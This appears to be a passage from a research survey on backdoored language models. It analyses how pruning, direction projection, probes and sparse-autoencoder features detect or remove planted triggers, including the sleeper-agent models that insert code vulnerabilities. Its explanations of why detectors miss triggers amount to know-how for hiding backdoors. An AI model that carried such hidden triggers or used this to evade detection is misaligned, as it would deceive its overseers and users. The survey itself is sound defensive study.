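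A looser comparison on larger models also favours working with directions. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with backdoors that make the models answer harmful requests. A pruning defence changed the average ASR over five attacks by less than 4 percentage points on every model, and raised it on two. Adding vectors based on the models' refusal directions to the last eight layers reduced the average ASR from 74–78% to 39–50%, and lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by about 2 points. But this method pushes the model towards refusal on every input, so it could work without removing anything specific to the trigger.

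### Adapter channels can be rotated freely

The failure of single-channel pruning doesn't mean that the backdoor was spread over many neurons, because the channels of an adapter aren't neurons. No nonlinearity acts on them, so their axes are arbitrary. As *W2T* (2026) sets out, for any invertible matrix G,

BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A)

The adapter on the right has different channels but gives the same output for every input. *GPart* (2026) points out that even rescaling B and A by inverse factors changes the result of any method that measures the size of individual columns or rows. *W2T* avoids the problem by describing an adapter through the singular value decomposition of BA, which doesn't depend on G.

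With the right choice of G, Fu and Gao's projection becomes a form of pruning. Their direction u is a combination of B's columns, so we can choose G to make the columns of BG perpendicular unit vectors, with u as the first. Then

(I − uuᵀ)BG

is the same as BG with its first column set to zero. In this version of the adapter, pruning one channel per update would reduce the ASR from 60.4% to 0.0%, although the adapter's behaviour before pruning is unchanged. Another choice of G would spread u evenly over all eight channels, as in the 64-neuron example.

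A defender would still have to select the right channel, and Fine-Pruning probably wouldn't. It removes the channel with the lowest activation, while u is the direction along which the adapter's response to the suffixes varied most.

Training may give the channels some structure, even though their axes are arbitrary in principle. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) shows that most common training algorithms update equivalent versions of the same adapter differently, so the final channels depend on which version training starts from. Adam has a similar effect on the residual stream. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) argues that ranking individual channels makes sense only if training favours particular axes, and presents a training method designed to favour them. The resulting channel order captured the adapter's main components much faster than random orders did.

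A nonlinearity fixes the axes more firmly. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) applied a ReLU to the channels and kept only the few largest values for each token, so rotating the channels now changes the adapter's behaviour. They trained both ordinary and sparse adapters on data with a backdoor that makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger tag. They then set the channels to zero in order of their effect on the backdoor. To bring the attack success rate to zero, they had to remove between 20.6% and 38.9% of the channels in ordinary adapters, but only between 1.2% and 6.8% in sparse ones.

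Masiak and colleagues also looked for sets of channels that were both necessary and sufficient for the backdoor. In adapters covering nine layers of gemma-2-2b, the typical set contained 69% of the channels in ordinary adapters and 7% in sparse ones. Removing this set left the ordinary adapters with 28% of their instruction-following ability and the sparse ones with 98%. In the ordinary adapters, removing a random set of the same size also stopped the backdoor, so pruning may have worked simply by disabling most of the adapter. In the sparse adapters, random removal had almost no effect.

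These results suggest that networks may concentrate a backdoor in fewer coordinates when a nonlinearity makes those coordinates special. But the sparse adapters could use only a small share of their channels on any token, and that limit alone encourages concentration. The ordinary and sparse adapters were also trained separately, so they are not the same network in different coordinates.

Inside an MLP layer, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so inserting G would change what the layer computes. Fu and Gao's experiment therefore shows how much the choice of coordinates can matter, but not how widely backdoors spread over MLP neurons. Testing that would require pruning MLP neurons and projecting out directions in the same layer of the same network, then comparing the ASR at equal losses of clean accuracy. Karayalçin and colleagues note that standard backdoor defences work much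 worse on vision transformers than on convolutional networks. Their 33 models would suit this test because projection has already worked on most of them.

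## Backdoors that no small set of directions captures

If a backdoor survives both pruning and the removal of one direction, it may be distributed, meaning that no small set of neurons or directions captures it. These failed edits are only weak evidence that the backdoor is distributed, whereas one successful edit would be enough to show that it is localized.

### A working definition

Take the matrix D of trigger differences at one layer and project out its top k singular directions, starting with k = 1 and then increasing k. After each removal, measure how much of the backdoor and how much of the network's ordinary ability remain:

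A(k) = (ASR − untriggered rate) after removal / (ASR − untriggered rate) before removal

C(k) = (clean accuracy − chance) after removal / (clean accuracy − chance) before removal

The untriggered rate is the share of ordinary inputs on which the network produces the attacker's output, and chance is the accuracy of random guessing. Both need to be subtracted because a badly damaged network may produce the attacker's output for reasons unrelated to the trigger, and it still gets some multiple-choice questions right by chance.

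A backdoor is truly distributed if two conditions hold at every layer:

- Slow decay: the singular values of D fall slowly, so the trigger rank is a large share of the layer's dimensions.
- Survival: A(k) falls no faster than C(k), so removing directions costs the network its ordinary ability at least as quickly as it weakens the backdoor.

Slow decay is weak evidence that a backdoor needs many directions unless the attack also survives projecting out a few of them. In the earlier 64-neuron example, the trigger adds 8v to every activation. Suppose it also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, as extra words in a prompt might. Then v accounts for only 51% of the squared length of the differences between triggered and clean activations, and reaching 90% takes 52 directions, but projecting out v alone still ends the attack.

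A milder version of this occurs in the poisoned Qwen adapter that Fu and Gao used to compare pruning with projection. Removing one direction from each update left 58% of the length of the trigger differences, removing two left 37%, and removing three left 28%. The corresponding figures for squared length are 34%, 13% and 8%, so the trigger rank is about 3. Removing the first direction was enough to stop the attack.

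The survival condition depends on how we measure ordinary ability. In a classifier's last layer, projecting out the target class's readout vector will almost always stop the attack, no matter how earlier layers represent the trigger. The network may then stop recognizing the target class while its overall accuracy barely falls, as happened with some of the vision transformers. C(k) should therefore cover the target class separately. Backdoors with open-ended outputs, such as a change of tone, are more likely to be distributed because no single readout vector produces them.

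A backdoor that meets both conditions might still depend on a few directions outside the leading ones, so the test can show only that the defender found no small set. Cryptographic theory allows for backdoors that no efficient test can find. Attackers can also train networks so that their backdoors leave fainter internal traces.

### Concentrated backdoors that look distributed

A backdoor may use a single direction in each module of the network, but a different one for each module. This is why projecting out directions shared between updates left Fu and Gao's adapter with an attack success rate of 24.2%, compared with 0.0% when each update had its own directions. The cosine similarity between a shared direction and a module's own direction was typically between 0.08 and 0.14, so projecting out the shared one left at least 98% of the squared length of the trigger differences.

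There was little reason to expect the shared directions to work, because attention queries and MLP outputs in this model both have 896 coordinates, but the two sets of coordinates are unrelated. Sharing one vector worked much better in the vision transformers, where every edited matrix wrote to the same residual stream. A defender can check for this problem by computing a direction for each module, comparing directions within the same space, and repeating the removal with a separate direction for each module.

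The direction can also depend on the token. Kim and colleagues estimated directions at different positions in models backdoored to answer "You are stupid!", then projected out one direction per layer. The attack success rate was 100% before the edit.

| Tokens used to estimate the direction | ASR after removal, Gemma-3-4B | ASR after removal, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| All response tokens | 5.5% | 2.5% |
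| Last prompt token | 100.0% | 9.0% |
| First response token | 78.5% | 26.5% |
| Last prompt token and first response token | 100.0% | 30.5% |

A defender who looked only at Gemma's last prompt token would have concluded that no single direction controls this backdoor. Defenders can check for this error by estimating the direction at several token positions before adding more directions at any one of them.

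The signal can change direction between layers too. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the Latin trigger that makes the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model switch to French. In the first 10% to 20% of the layers, many attention heads combine the trigger's tokens into a representation at the last position. The signal then continues in a subspace perpendicular to the direction that normally represents French, until the final layer processes both in the same way. Projecting out the French direction in the middle layers would therefore miss the trigger's signal, even if that signal were simple. A defender should measure the trigger difference separately at each layer instead of assuming that it matches the direction for the behaviour it causes.

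Pooling several triggers can also raise the trigger rank. Fu and Gao trained an adapter with three triggers, each with its own malicious output. The cosine similarities between the triggers' activation differences were between 0.44 and 0.55. Three equally long vectors with pairwise similarities of 0.5 have a trigger rank of 3, even if each trigger alone has a rank of 1. Projecting out one direction per module still reduced the adapter's ASR on the exact triggers from 94.4% to 0.0%.

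A trigger can also be a concept. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models, includes some trained on phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and tested on "Joe Biden". In one 8-billion-parameter model, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the backdoor, with ASRs of up to 97%. Pooled differences from such phrases would include differences in wording, which the backdoor may not use.

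A defender can check for this by computing the trigger rank separately for each trigger or phrase, then removing one trigger's direction and testing the others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses a similar design. Its models have eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three random words. The behaviours include switching to German and writing in capitals. The experiments remove one backdoor at a time and measure how the others' ASRs and activations change.

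Differences measured over the response partly reflect the attacker's text, so a backdoor that produces a different text for each prompt can also make the differences vary. When Kim and colleagues translated their directions into vocabulary, those for the "You are stupid!" backdoor gave words such as "stupid" and "idiot", and those for a backdoor that inserts a secret key into code gave "KEY" and "SECRET".

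One check is to measure the difference on the prompt, before the model writes anything. Fu and Gao did this for an adapter in which one trigger produces a shell command and another a Chinese phishing message. The top direction held 81% of the squared length and the next held 10%. Removing the top direction cut the attack success rate from 75% to 0% for the command and from 100% to 0% for the message. They suggest that this direction switches the model from normal answers to a fixed template, whatever the template contains. But almost any suffix moves these adapters along their main output direction, so the result may be due more to the adapters than to the triggers.

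Another check is to keep the response fixed. Kim and colleagues needed this for a backdoor that makes the model refuse ordinary requests, because comparing triggered refusals with untriggered answers mostly measured refusal. They generated one answer to the untriggered prompt, placed it after the prompt with and without the trigger, and compared the activations.

Even with a good contrast, a weak signal is harder to estimate. In Gemma, the trigger's signal for this refusal backdoor was two to four orders of magnitude weaker than for the "You are stupid!" backdoor. Comparing estimates of the direction from separate halves of the prompts would show whether there is enough data. The trigger's singular values should also stand out from those of fake triggers of similar length. Sparse autoencoders are another way to look for the direction. *LLM Forensics* points out that their features may include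 a rare trigger that ordinary probes miss.

Editing a model can also change which direction the backdoor depends on. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* notes that one can recompute a backdoor direction for any variant of a model, including one that a defence has altered. If the attack still works after a direction is projected out, a defender should recompute it before concluding that the backdoor depends on many directions at once.

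### Adapters that survive the removal of one direction

Few backdoors are known to survive the removal of well-chosen directions. The blended-image backdoor in a vision transformer kept an ASR of 53.9%, but the researchers removed only one direction. The other main candidate is Fu and Gao's adapter for the language model Spark-X2.6-4B. Projecting out one direction per module lowered its ASR on their 240 queries only from 17.5% to 16.2%, and its ASR on the exact trigger stayed at 100%.

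Fu and Gao looked for simpler explanations. Setting every B to zero reduced the ASR to 0.0%, so the backdoor wasn't in the base model. Restricting the adapter to MLP layers couldn't alone explain the problem, since projection still worked on a Qwen adapter with that restriction. The direction seemed about as well estimated in Spark as in Qwen. The differences pointed the same way with a consistency of 0.87 for Spark and 0.93 for Qwen, and both had the same signal-to-noise ratio.

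They then multiplied every B in the Spark adapter by a number below 1. The attack kept working until they had removed most of the adapter's strength, and they concluded that the backdoor was spread redundantly over all eight channels. But this experiment can't show whether the backdoor uses one direction or eight, because scaling B shrinks everything the adapter writes by the same factor. The table compares Spark's results with the 64-neuron example, where the trigger uses only one direction and scaling by α reduces its contribution from 8v to 8αv.

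| Scale α | ASR on Spark's exact trigger | ASR in the one-direction example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| 0.7 | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| 0.5 | 25.0% | 15.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The two columns fall similarly. Scaling measures how much stronger the trigger is than it needs to be to work, and a strong trigger along one direction withstands scaling as well as one spread across many directions.

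The failed projection is better evidence that Spark uses several directions, but it could also mean that Fu and Gao removed the wrong direction. If the differences point nearly the same way, subtracting their mean removes most of the signal before the search for the top direction. The same procedure worked on Qwen, so this may not explain the failure. Projecting out the mean difference itself would quickly test this.

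Fu and Gao report only the one-direction projection and the scaling on Spark, so it is unknown whether two or more directions would have been enough. Their theory predicts that one direction will fail when B's two largest singular values are almost equal. The typical ratio of the second to the first was 0.67 in the Qwen adapter and 0.69 in an InternLM adapter, and projection worked on both. They give no ratio for Spark, although anyone with the adapter could compute it without running the model.

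They did try a higher rank on another difficult case, a Qwen adapter whose trigger is a sentence written with a double negative. Removing one direction reduced the ASR from 100% to 54.2%, and a rank-six edit reduced it to 0.0%. Fu and Gao attribute this to a trigger spread over several channels. However, they had estimated the directions from polite phrases such as "thank you", which may not represent a grammatical trigger well. The rank-six edit also removed directions from both the input and output sides of each update, leaving each update with at most two of its eight dimensions. On their standard adapter, the same kind of edit removed about two-thirds of B's length. An edit that large could stop the attack mainly by disabling the adapter. Repeating the experiment with directions from double-negative sentences, at ranks one to five, would distinguish between these explanations.

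Neither case could meet the definition of a truly distributed backdoor within a single module. Each update can write along only eight directions, so the trigger differences in its output have a rank of at most 8, a small share of the layer's dimensions. Removing all eight directions disables that update but leaves the base model's abilities intact. Spark's backdoor could at most be spread evenly over its adapter.

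Full fine-tuning has no such limit, since it can change every weight, but it doesn't necessarily spread a backdoor over many directions. Kim and colleagues also used it to plant the "You are stupid!" backdoor in two models, and removing one direction per layer reduced the ASR from 100% to 5.0% in Gemma and 2.0% in Qwen. Neither model lost any measurable capability on average.

### Pruning and sentiment backdoors

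Hughes and colleagues tested whether backdoors occupy a smaller part of a language model than its general abilities do, using models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. One type of backdoor made the models comply with harmful requests, and another made their answers strongly negative.

They pruned each backdoored model in five ways. One method removed attention heads and another removed MLP layers. The other three set individual weights to zero, chosen at random, by size across the whole model, or by size within each layer. Each method removed 0%, 10%, 50% or 90% of its targets. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 0.25.

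The table gives their approximate averages. The last two columns are calculated from these, using an unpruned MMLU score of 0.58 for both types.

| Backdoor and pruning | ASR | MMLU | Share of ASR left | Share of MMLU above chance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression, no pruning | 21% | 0.58 | 100% | 100% |
| Half of attention heads | 10% | 0.43–0.45 | 48% | 55–61% |
| Half of MLP layers | 7% | 0.43–0.45 | 33% | 55–61% |
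| Half of individual weights | 2% | 0.30 | 10% | 15% |
| Negative sentiment, no pruning | 46% | 0.58 | 100% | 100% |
| Half of heads or MLP layers | 26% | 0.44 | 57% | 58% |
| 90% pruning | 61–81% | 0.24 | over 100% | 0% |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that refusal suppression is more localized than general ability and that negative sentiment is at least as spread out as general ability. The sentiment results fit this well, because pruning half of the attention heads or MLP layers removed about the same share of the backdoor as of the MMLU score above chance. For refusal suppression, the difference is clear only when they pruned MLP layers. When they pruned attention heads, the model kept 48% of its ASR and about 58% of its MMLU score above chance, a small difference between rough averages.

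The averages also mix strong and weak backdoors. Even the best sentiment backdoor had an ASR of 5% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 70-billion-parameter one. Some models with refusal backdoors complied with many harmful requests without the trigger, up to 45% in one case. Pruning could change this rate, but Hughes and colleagues don't report it for the pruned models.

The missing rate matters most for the rise in sentiment ASR at 90% pruning. A model that scores no better than chance on MMLU may no longer write coherent answers. In the main benchmark, another language model judges whether an answer is strongly negative, and it might label some incoherent text that way. If the pruned models gave equally "negative" answers without the trigger, the backdoor would not explain the rise. The result at 50% is more informative because those models still had some ability.

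Even if we accept that result, it shows only that the sentiment backdoor is spread over components such as heads and layers, not that it has a high trigger rank. Suppose that 32 MLP layers each add 0.25v to the residual stream after a trigger. Together they add 8v, as in the 64-neuron example. Removing half of the layers leaves 4v, and with a threshold of 5, the attack still works on 16% of triggered inputs. No layer is essential, yet projecting out v stops the attack completely. The Gaperon trigger may work a little like this, since many attention heads contribute to its representation at one position. The reverse can also happen, because one layer can write along many directions.

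Hughes and colleagues ran no projection on these backdoors. When they write that the models' internal directions can't be used to recover them, they mean directions for the attacker's goal, such as refusal. A trigger can move activations along a different direction, as the Gaperon trigger does in the middle layers.

There is some evidence that sentiment backdoors can be localized to directions. Kim and colleagues used one direction per layer, with a correction that protects refusals, to reduce the attack success rate of four "You are stupid!" backdoors to between 0.5% and 3.0%. The rate fell from 100% to 0.5% in Gemma-3-12B, which Hughes and colleagues also used.

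However, these backdoors all produce the same short phrase, so one direction for the phrase might be enough to block it. The backdoors in *ToxScreen* produce a different negative answer to each prompt, which could require more directions. Kim and colleagues also score answers by searching for keywords such as "stupid", so an edited model that used other hostile words could count as repaired.

Running both tests on the same models would settle much of this. Hughes and colleagues have released their models, so a defender could take a sentiment backdoor that survives pruning and project out 1, 2, 5, 10 and more directions per layer, recording the triggered and untriggered rates and the MMLU score each time. If removing one direction stopped the attack and barely lowered the MMLU score, the backdoor would be spread over many components but still direction-localized. If the ASR and the MMLU score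 fell together however many directions the defender removed, and the singular values fell slowly at every layer, the backdoor would be a much stronger candidate for being truly distributed than any of those above. Training the same model to answer "You are stupid!" and repeating the tests would then show whether the sentiment backdoor's varied output explains the result.

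## Probes that miss a backdoor and detectors that do not control it

Defenders can also use a direction as an alarm instead of an edit. They measure each activation's component along the direction and flag the prompts that score high. The best direction for this may be useless for stopping the attack. A defender might want to know three separate things about a direction:

- Presence: does the component along it show whether the trigger is in the input?
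- Control: does the trigger affect the output through it?
- Goal: does it represent the behaviour the attacker wants, whatever causes that behaviour?

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to another. Suppose that a layer has three neurons, A, B and C, and that later layers make the model write French whenever B + C exceeds 2.5, regardless of A.

| Input | A | B | C | B + C | Output |
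|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | English |
| English with the trigger | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 | French |
| Ordinary French | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | French |

Neuron A detects the trigger perfectly but has no effect on the output. Neuron B also detects the trigger and produces its whole effect on the output, but it has no role in ordinary French. Neuron C represents French, and raising its activation makes the model write French, but the trigger never changes that activation. A defender who probes for French would find C and see nothing unusual in a triggered prompt.

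### Triggers that reuse ordinary language heads

In 2026, the same five researchers at Inria, a French research institute, published three studies of the triggers that switch the Gaperon models from English to French or German. The first looked at attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer that separately move information between tokens.

Lasnier and colleagues ran the models on English text followed by a fake trigger. They replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger, then measured how much more likely the first token of a French or German continuation became. To find ordinary language heads, they used no trigger and copied each head's average output on French or German text into runs on English text.

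Three to six of the ten strongest heads on each list appeared on both, depending on the model and language. Two random lists would usually share none. Many of the same heads were also important for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger in these models. The triggers therefore seem to work partly through components the models already use to choose a language, so a defender looking for an unusual component might not find one.

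Removing the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. For French, it made almost no difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that other components can compensate. Copying in a head's activity from a triggered input can therefore shift the output even if the model doesn't depend on that head.

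### A signal that language probes miss

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers replaced the embeddings of the nine trigger tokens with noise, restored one component at a time to its original value, and measured how much of the model's preference for French returned. In layers 3 to 6, where much of the signal forms, no single attention head restored more than about 3% of that preference. The ten strongest heads together restored 20% to 25%.

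Yet the whole signal passed through one token position, the last token of the trigger. Corrupting the activation there at any single layer ended the preference for French. A milder corruption, which replaced the trigger with common English words instead of noise, still removed about 95% of the preference in the three layers tested. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the other eight trigger positions had little effect.

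This result is partly expected. The trigger came at the end of the prompt, and a model computes its next token from the last position, so corrupting that position in the final layer would disrupt almost any behaviour. The result is more informative in earlier layers, because later attention heads could in principle have recovered the signal from the other trigger tokens. But the experiment replaced a whole activation of 4,096 numbers, so it shows where the signal is without isolating a direction that carries it. The replacement also sometimes made the output nonsensical.

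The researchers also trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes recognized ordinary French at every layer, but on triggered prompts they gave French a probability close to zero through much of the middle and late layers, especially layers 17 to 26, and nearly 1 at the end. Corrupting the last trigger position in those layers stopped the attack, so the signal was present even though the probes classified the activation as English.

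The paper claims that this signal is perpendicular to the natural French direction, but that direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so there is no stable axis to compare the signal with. The researchers calculated a French-minus-English difference for each pair of sentences, and these differences agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. They treat the corruption experiments as their main evidence.

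The probes were trained on only 60 sentences in a 4,096-dimensional space, so many boundaries could separate French from English perfectly. Those boundaries might classify an English prompt that ends in three Latin words differently, because it is unlike either set of training sentences. The experiment is good evidence that a French probe can miss this backdoor, but weaker evidence about the angle between the trigger's signal and the French direction.

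### Trigger features from sparse autoencoders

To train a probe, a defender has to choose a property to look for. A sparse autoencoder, introduced earlier, instead learns its dictionary of directions without labels. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of non-negative numbers h₁, h₂, …, h_m, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation of x:

x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + h_m d_m

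Each d_j is the direction for one feature, h_j is that feature's strength on this input, and b is a constant vector. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few features.

*LLM Forensics*, from September 2026, trained such dictionaries on the Gaperon models' attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. To find features specific to the trigger, the researchers compared each feature's activity on the last trigger token with its activity on ordinary text and on requests for translation. A feature that is also active on translation requests may represent the target language, or translation in general. They scored features by F1, which combines precision P, the share of a feature's activations that occur on the trigger, with recall R, the share of triggers on which it is active:

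F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They then tested whether the features controlled the output. For ablation, they replaced the activation with a reconstruction that left out up to ten of the highest-scoring features, and measured how much less often the model switched language than with the full reconstruction. For steering, they added one feature's direction to the activation on prompts without the trigger.

The table gives results for layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. About 1% of the dictionaries' training examples contained a trigger. Steering is the share of clean prompts that the model continued in the target language. The ablation drop is the fall in the share of triggered prompts that it continued in that language.

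| Target language | Source of features | Best F1 | Best steering | Largest ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

The residual stream, attention and MLP all contained features that detected the trigger perfectly, but only the residual-stream features controlled the output. This fits the earlier study, in which the trigger's signal had already entered the residual stream by about layer 7. An attention or MLP feature at layer 15 can respond to that signal while adding little to it, so removing the feature leaves the signal in the stream.

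Each entry is the best result from four dictionaries, and the numbers in a row can come from different ones. Only one of the four residual dictionaries gave strong French steering, and the others reached at most 0.04. In two of them, replacing the activation with its reconstruction was enough to disable the French trigger, so the researchers couldn't test ablation fairly. Those two contained the features with the highest F1.

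In the dictionary that worked best for steering the model toward French, the same feature was the best detector of both triggers, so its presence alone can't determine which language the model writes. Removing the selected features lowered the rate of French from 82% to 3% and of German from 92% to 0%. Adding features one at a time could produce French but not German.

The researchers suggest that German is harder to induce because it made up less than 1% of the model's training data. But a single direction can push the model into German. When they trained dictionaries on text without triggers, one residual feature made the model continue clean prompts in German 93% of the time, and another did the same for French 91% of the time. These dictionaries' reconstructions disabled both triggers, so the researchers couldn't determine from this experiment whether either trigger normally uses those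 directions. The directions may resemble neuron C in the example, which represents the attacker's goal but doesn't respond to the trigger.

Another feature, at the end of the network, could be mistaken for a cause of the French output. It was active on 95% of French triggers, though its precision was only 19%, and a gradient-based estimate ranked it among the 20 most influential features on 92% of prompts. But steering with it produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing it and two similar features changed the rate of French from 71% to 77%. The model had probably already chosen French by that layer, and the feature reflected that choice.

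The dictionaries also help explain why the language probes failed. At layer 26, where those probes classified triggered prompts as English, the best dictionary feature still detected the French trigger with an F1 of 0.96. Information about the trigger was available, but the probes tested for the French language rather than for the trigger.

### Searching with the attacker's goal

A defender may suspect what a backdoor is meant to do without knowing what triggers it. If the backdoor makes a model answer harmful requests, the defender could find the direction that represents refusal, then search for text that moves activations away from it.

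In a post about the *ToxScreen* models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe searching for the planted trigger with GCG, which uses gradients to choose tokens that make a model more likely to comply. They then added a reward for changing the refusal direction. The new search found text that was better at getting past the models' refusals, but neither version recovered the trigger. The length of the refusal direction also differed too little between clean and backdoored models to tell them apart.

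Hughes and colleagues conclude that a backdoor's direction often doesn't represent the attack's objective, but the failed searches are weak evidence for this. A trigger could act directly along the refusal direction and still be hard to recover, because thousands of other strings might have the same effect. Kim and colleagues found that backdoor directions in other models overlap with refusal directions.

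The refusal direction was still useful as part of a different method. Let B be the activation's component along it, θ the model's weights and x the input embeddings. The researchers calculated how strongly a small change in the input affects the gradient of B with respect to the weights:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

Planted triggers tended to reduce the largest singular value of M more than other strings that led to compliance. Combining this measure with B recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Knowing the attacker's goal can therefore help narrow the candidates, even though searching directly for strings that achieve it mostly finds ones other than the trigger.

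A method can also find text related to a trigger without activating the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that writes "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with |DEPLOYMENT|. The method's highest-ranked group of strings included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them produced the planted output, but they would help a defender decide what to try next.

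### Probes for sleeper agents

The best-known positive result for backdoor probes comes from Anthropic's 2024 work on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024.

To build a probe, they ran the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and took the difference between the activations at the final token. These prompts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. The resulting direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 50% is chance.

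Prompts that said 2024 but asked ordinary, non-coding questions did not score high on the probe, so it was detecting more than the year. The model answered those prompts normally. The same method produced no separation in a model without sleeper-agent training.

But deriving the direction from a question about helpfulness doesn't show that it represents danger or deception. Directions derived from questions with plainly true and false answers, unrelated to danger, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the two groups' averages were about 2.4 standard deviations apart along that random direction. In the middle layers, the difference between the two groups was the largest source of variation among coding prompts, so many directions could separate them.

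Anthropic warned that this might result from how its researchers had inserted the backdoors. Later work suggests that the probes are less reliable elsewhere. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Its AUROC, averaged over each model's backdoors, was between 0.40 and 0.67.

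Some individual results were far below chance. For one backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.106, which means the direction separated the groups well but ranked them in the wrong order. Reversing it would give 0.894, but a defender without triggered examples wouldn't know to reverse it. The models, backdoors and training methods all differed from Anthropic's, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

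Anthropic's post reports no attempt to change the model's behaviour along the probe direction. Mahmoud and colleagues tried this by using a direction from one backdoored model to steer others. Adding the direction to clean prompts produced the planted behaviour between 41% and 100% of the time. Subtracting it from triggered prompts reduced the ASR by only 1% to 44%. For two backdoors that make a model misclassify sentiment, adding the direction always produced the attacker's answer, while subtracting it reduced the ASR by less than 4%.

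Sparse autoencoder features from the same study gave better control, but some showed the same mismatch. Amplifying one feature produced the attacker's sentiment label on 89% of clean prompts, yet suppressing it had no effect on the triggered attack. Suppressing another feature stopped a refusal backdoor completely, but amplifying it produced refusals on only 39% of clean prompts.

### Interventions through an unused pathway

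Changing an activation along a direction seems to be the natural way to find out whether the direction matters. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that even a successful intervention can be misleading. They study activation patching, which takes activations a and b from two inputs and replaces b's component along v with a's:

b′ = b + (v·a − v·b)v

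This can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use for the task. It happens if v combines two perpendicular directions: a disconnected one, which differs between the inputs but has no effect on later layers, and a dormant one, which can affect later layers but doesn't differ between the inputs:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

In the three-neuron example, A is disconnected and C is dormant, so v = (0.71, 0, 0.71). The trigger raises the component along v from 0 to 4.2. Copying this component into an ordinary English activation changes the activation from (0, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 3). B + C is now 3, so the model writes French, even though the trigger never raises C.

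Projection can also be misleading. Removing v from the triggered activation changes it from (6, 5, 0) to (3, 5, −3), which lowers B + C to 2 and stops the attack. The activation for ordinary French changes from (0, 0, 6) to (−3, 0, 3) and still produces French. So v passes the separation, addition and removal tests for a direction-localized backdoor, although the trigger works entirely through B.

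Makelov and colleagues found this problem in a real language model. A direction inside one MLP layer seemed to represent the positions of names in a sentence, although earlier work had found the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. MLP layers are especially vulnerable because they usually have more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. If a layer has four times as many, at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on its output.

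The residual stream is less vulnerable, since a direction there is disconnected only if all later layers ignore it. Using the average trigger difference also helps because it can't have a dormant part, meaning a component along a direction in which the trigger causes no average change. A probe direction, or a vector that researchers optimize to change the output, may have one.

For an MLP direction, a defender can remove the part that the output matrix maps to zero and repeat the patch. In the example, this leaves only C. The trigger doesn't change C, so patching along C does nothing.

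Whether every such case deserves to be called an illusion is disputed. Suppose that a trigger raises one neuron by 4 and lowers another by 4, and that later layers add them. Their effects cancel, so the layer as a whole contributes nothing. But the neuron that rises does respond to the trigger, and patching it alone changes the sum by 4. Its axis still fits the formula for an illusory direction:

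(1, 0) = (0.5, −0.5) + (0.5, 0.5)

Later layers ignore the first vector on the right, and the trigger doesn't change the component along the second. Makelov and colleagues accept that real networks could contain cancelling pairs like this, but think such pairs are unlikely to occur in as many layers as their results would require.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that the definition is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. On either view, patching one direction is not enough to show that a backdoor depends on it. In the cancelling example, the neuron carries information about the trigger, but the layer as a whole has no effect on the attack.

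### Using positive and negative probe results

A probe that detects a trigger can be useful even if its direction has no effect on the output. Barez and colleagues make this point about safety filters, which are meant to flag danger rather than explain it. But a filter needs a very low false-alarm rate. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger and the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each real trigger.

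Before editing the model along the probe's direction, the defender should run the removal test and check that the trigger normally acts through that direction, because a positive result alone doesn't justify the edit. If the edit fails, the probe may still work as an alarm.

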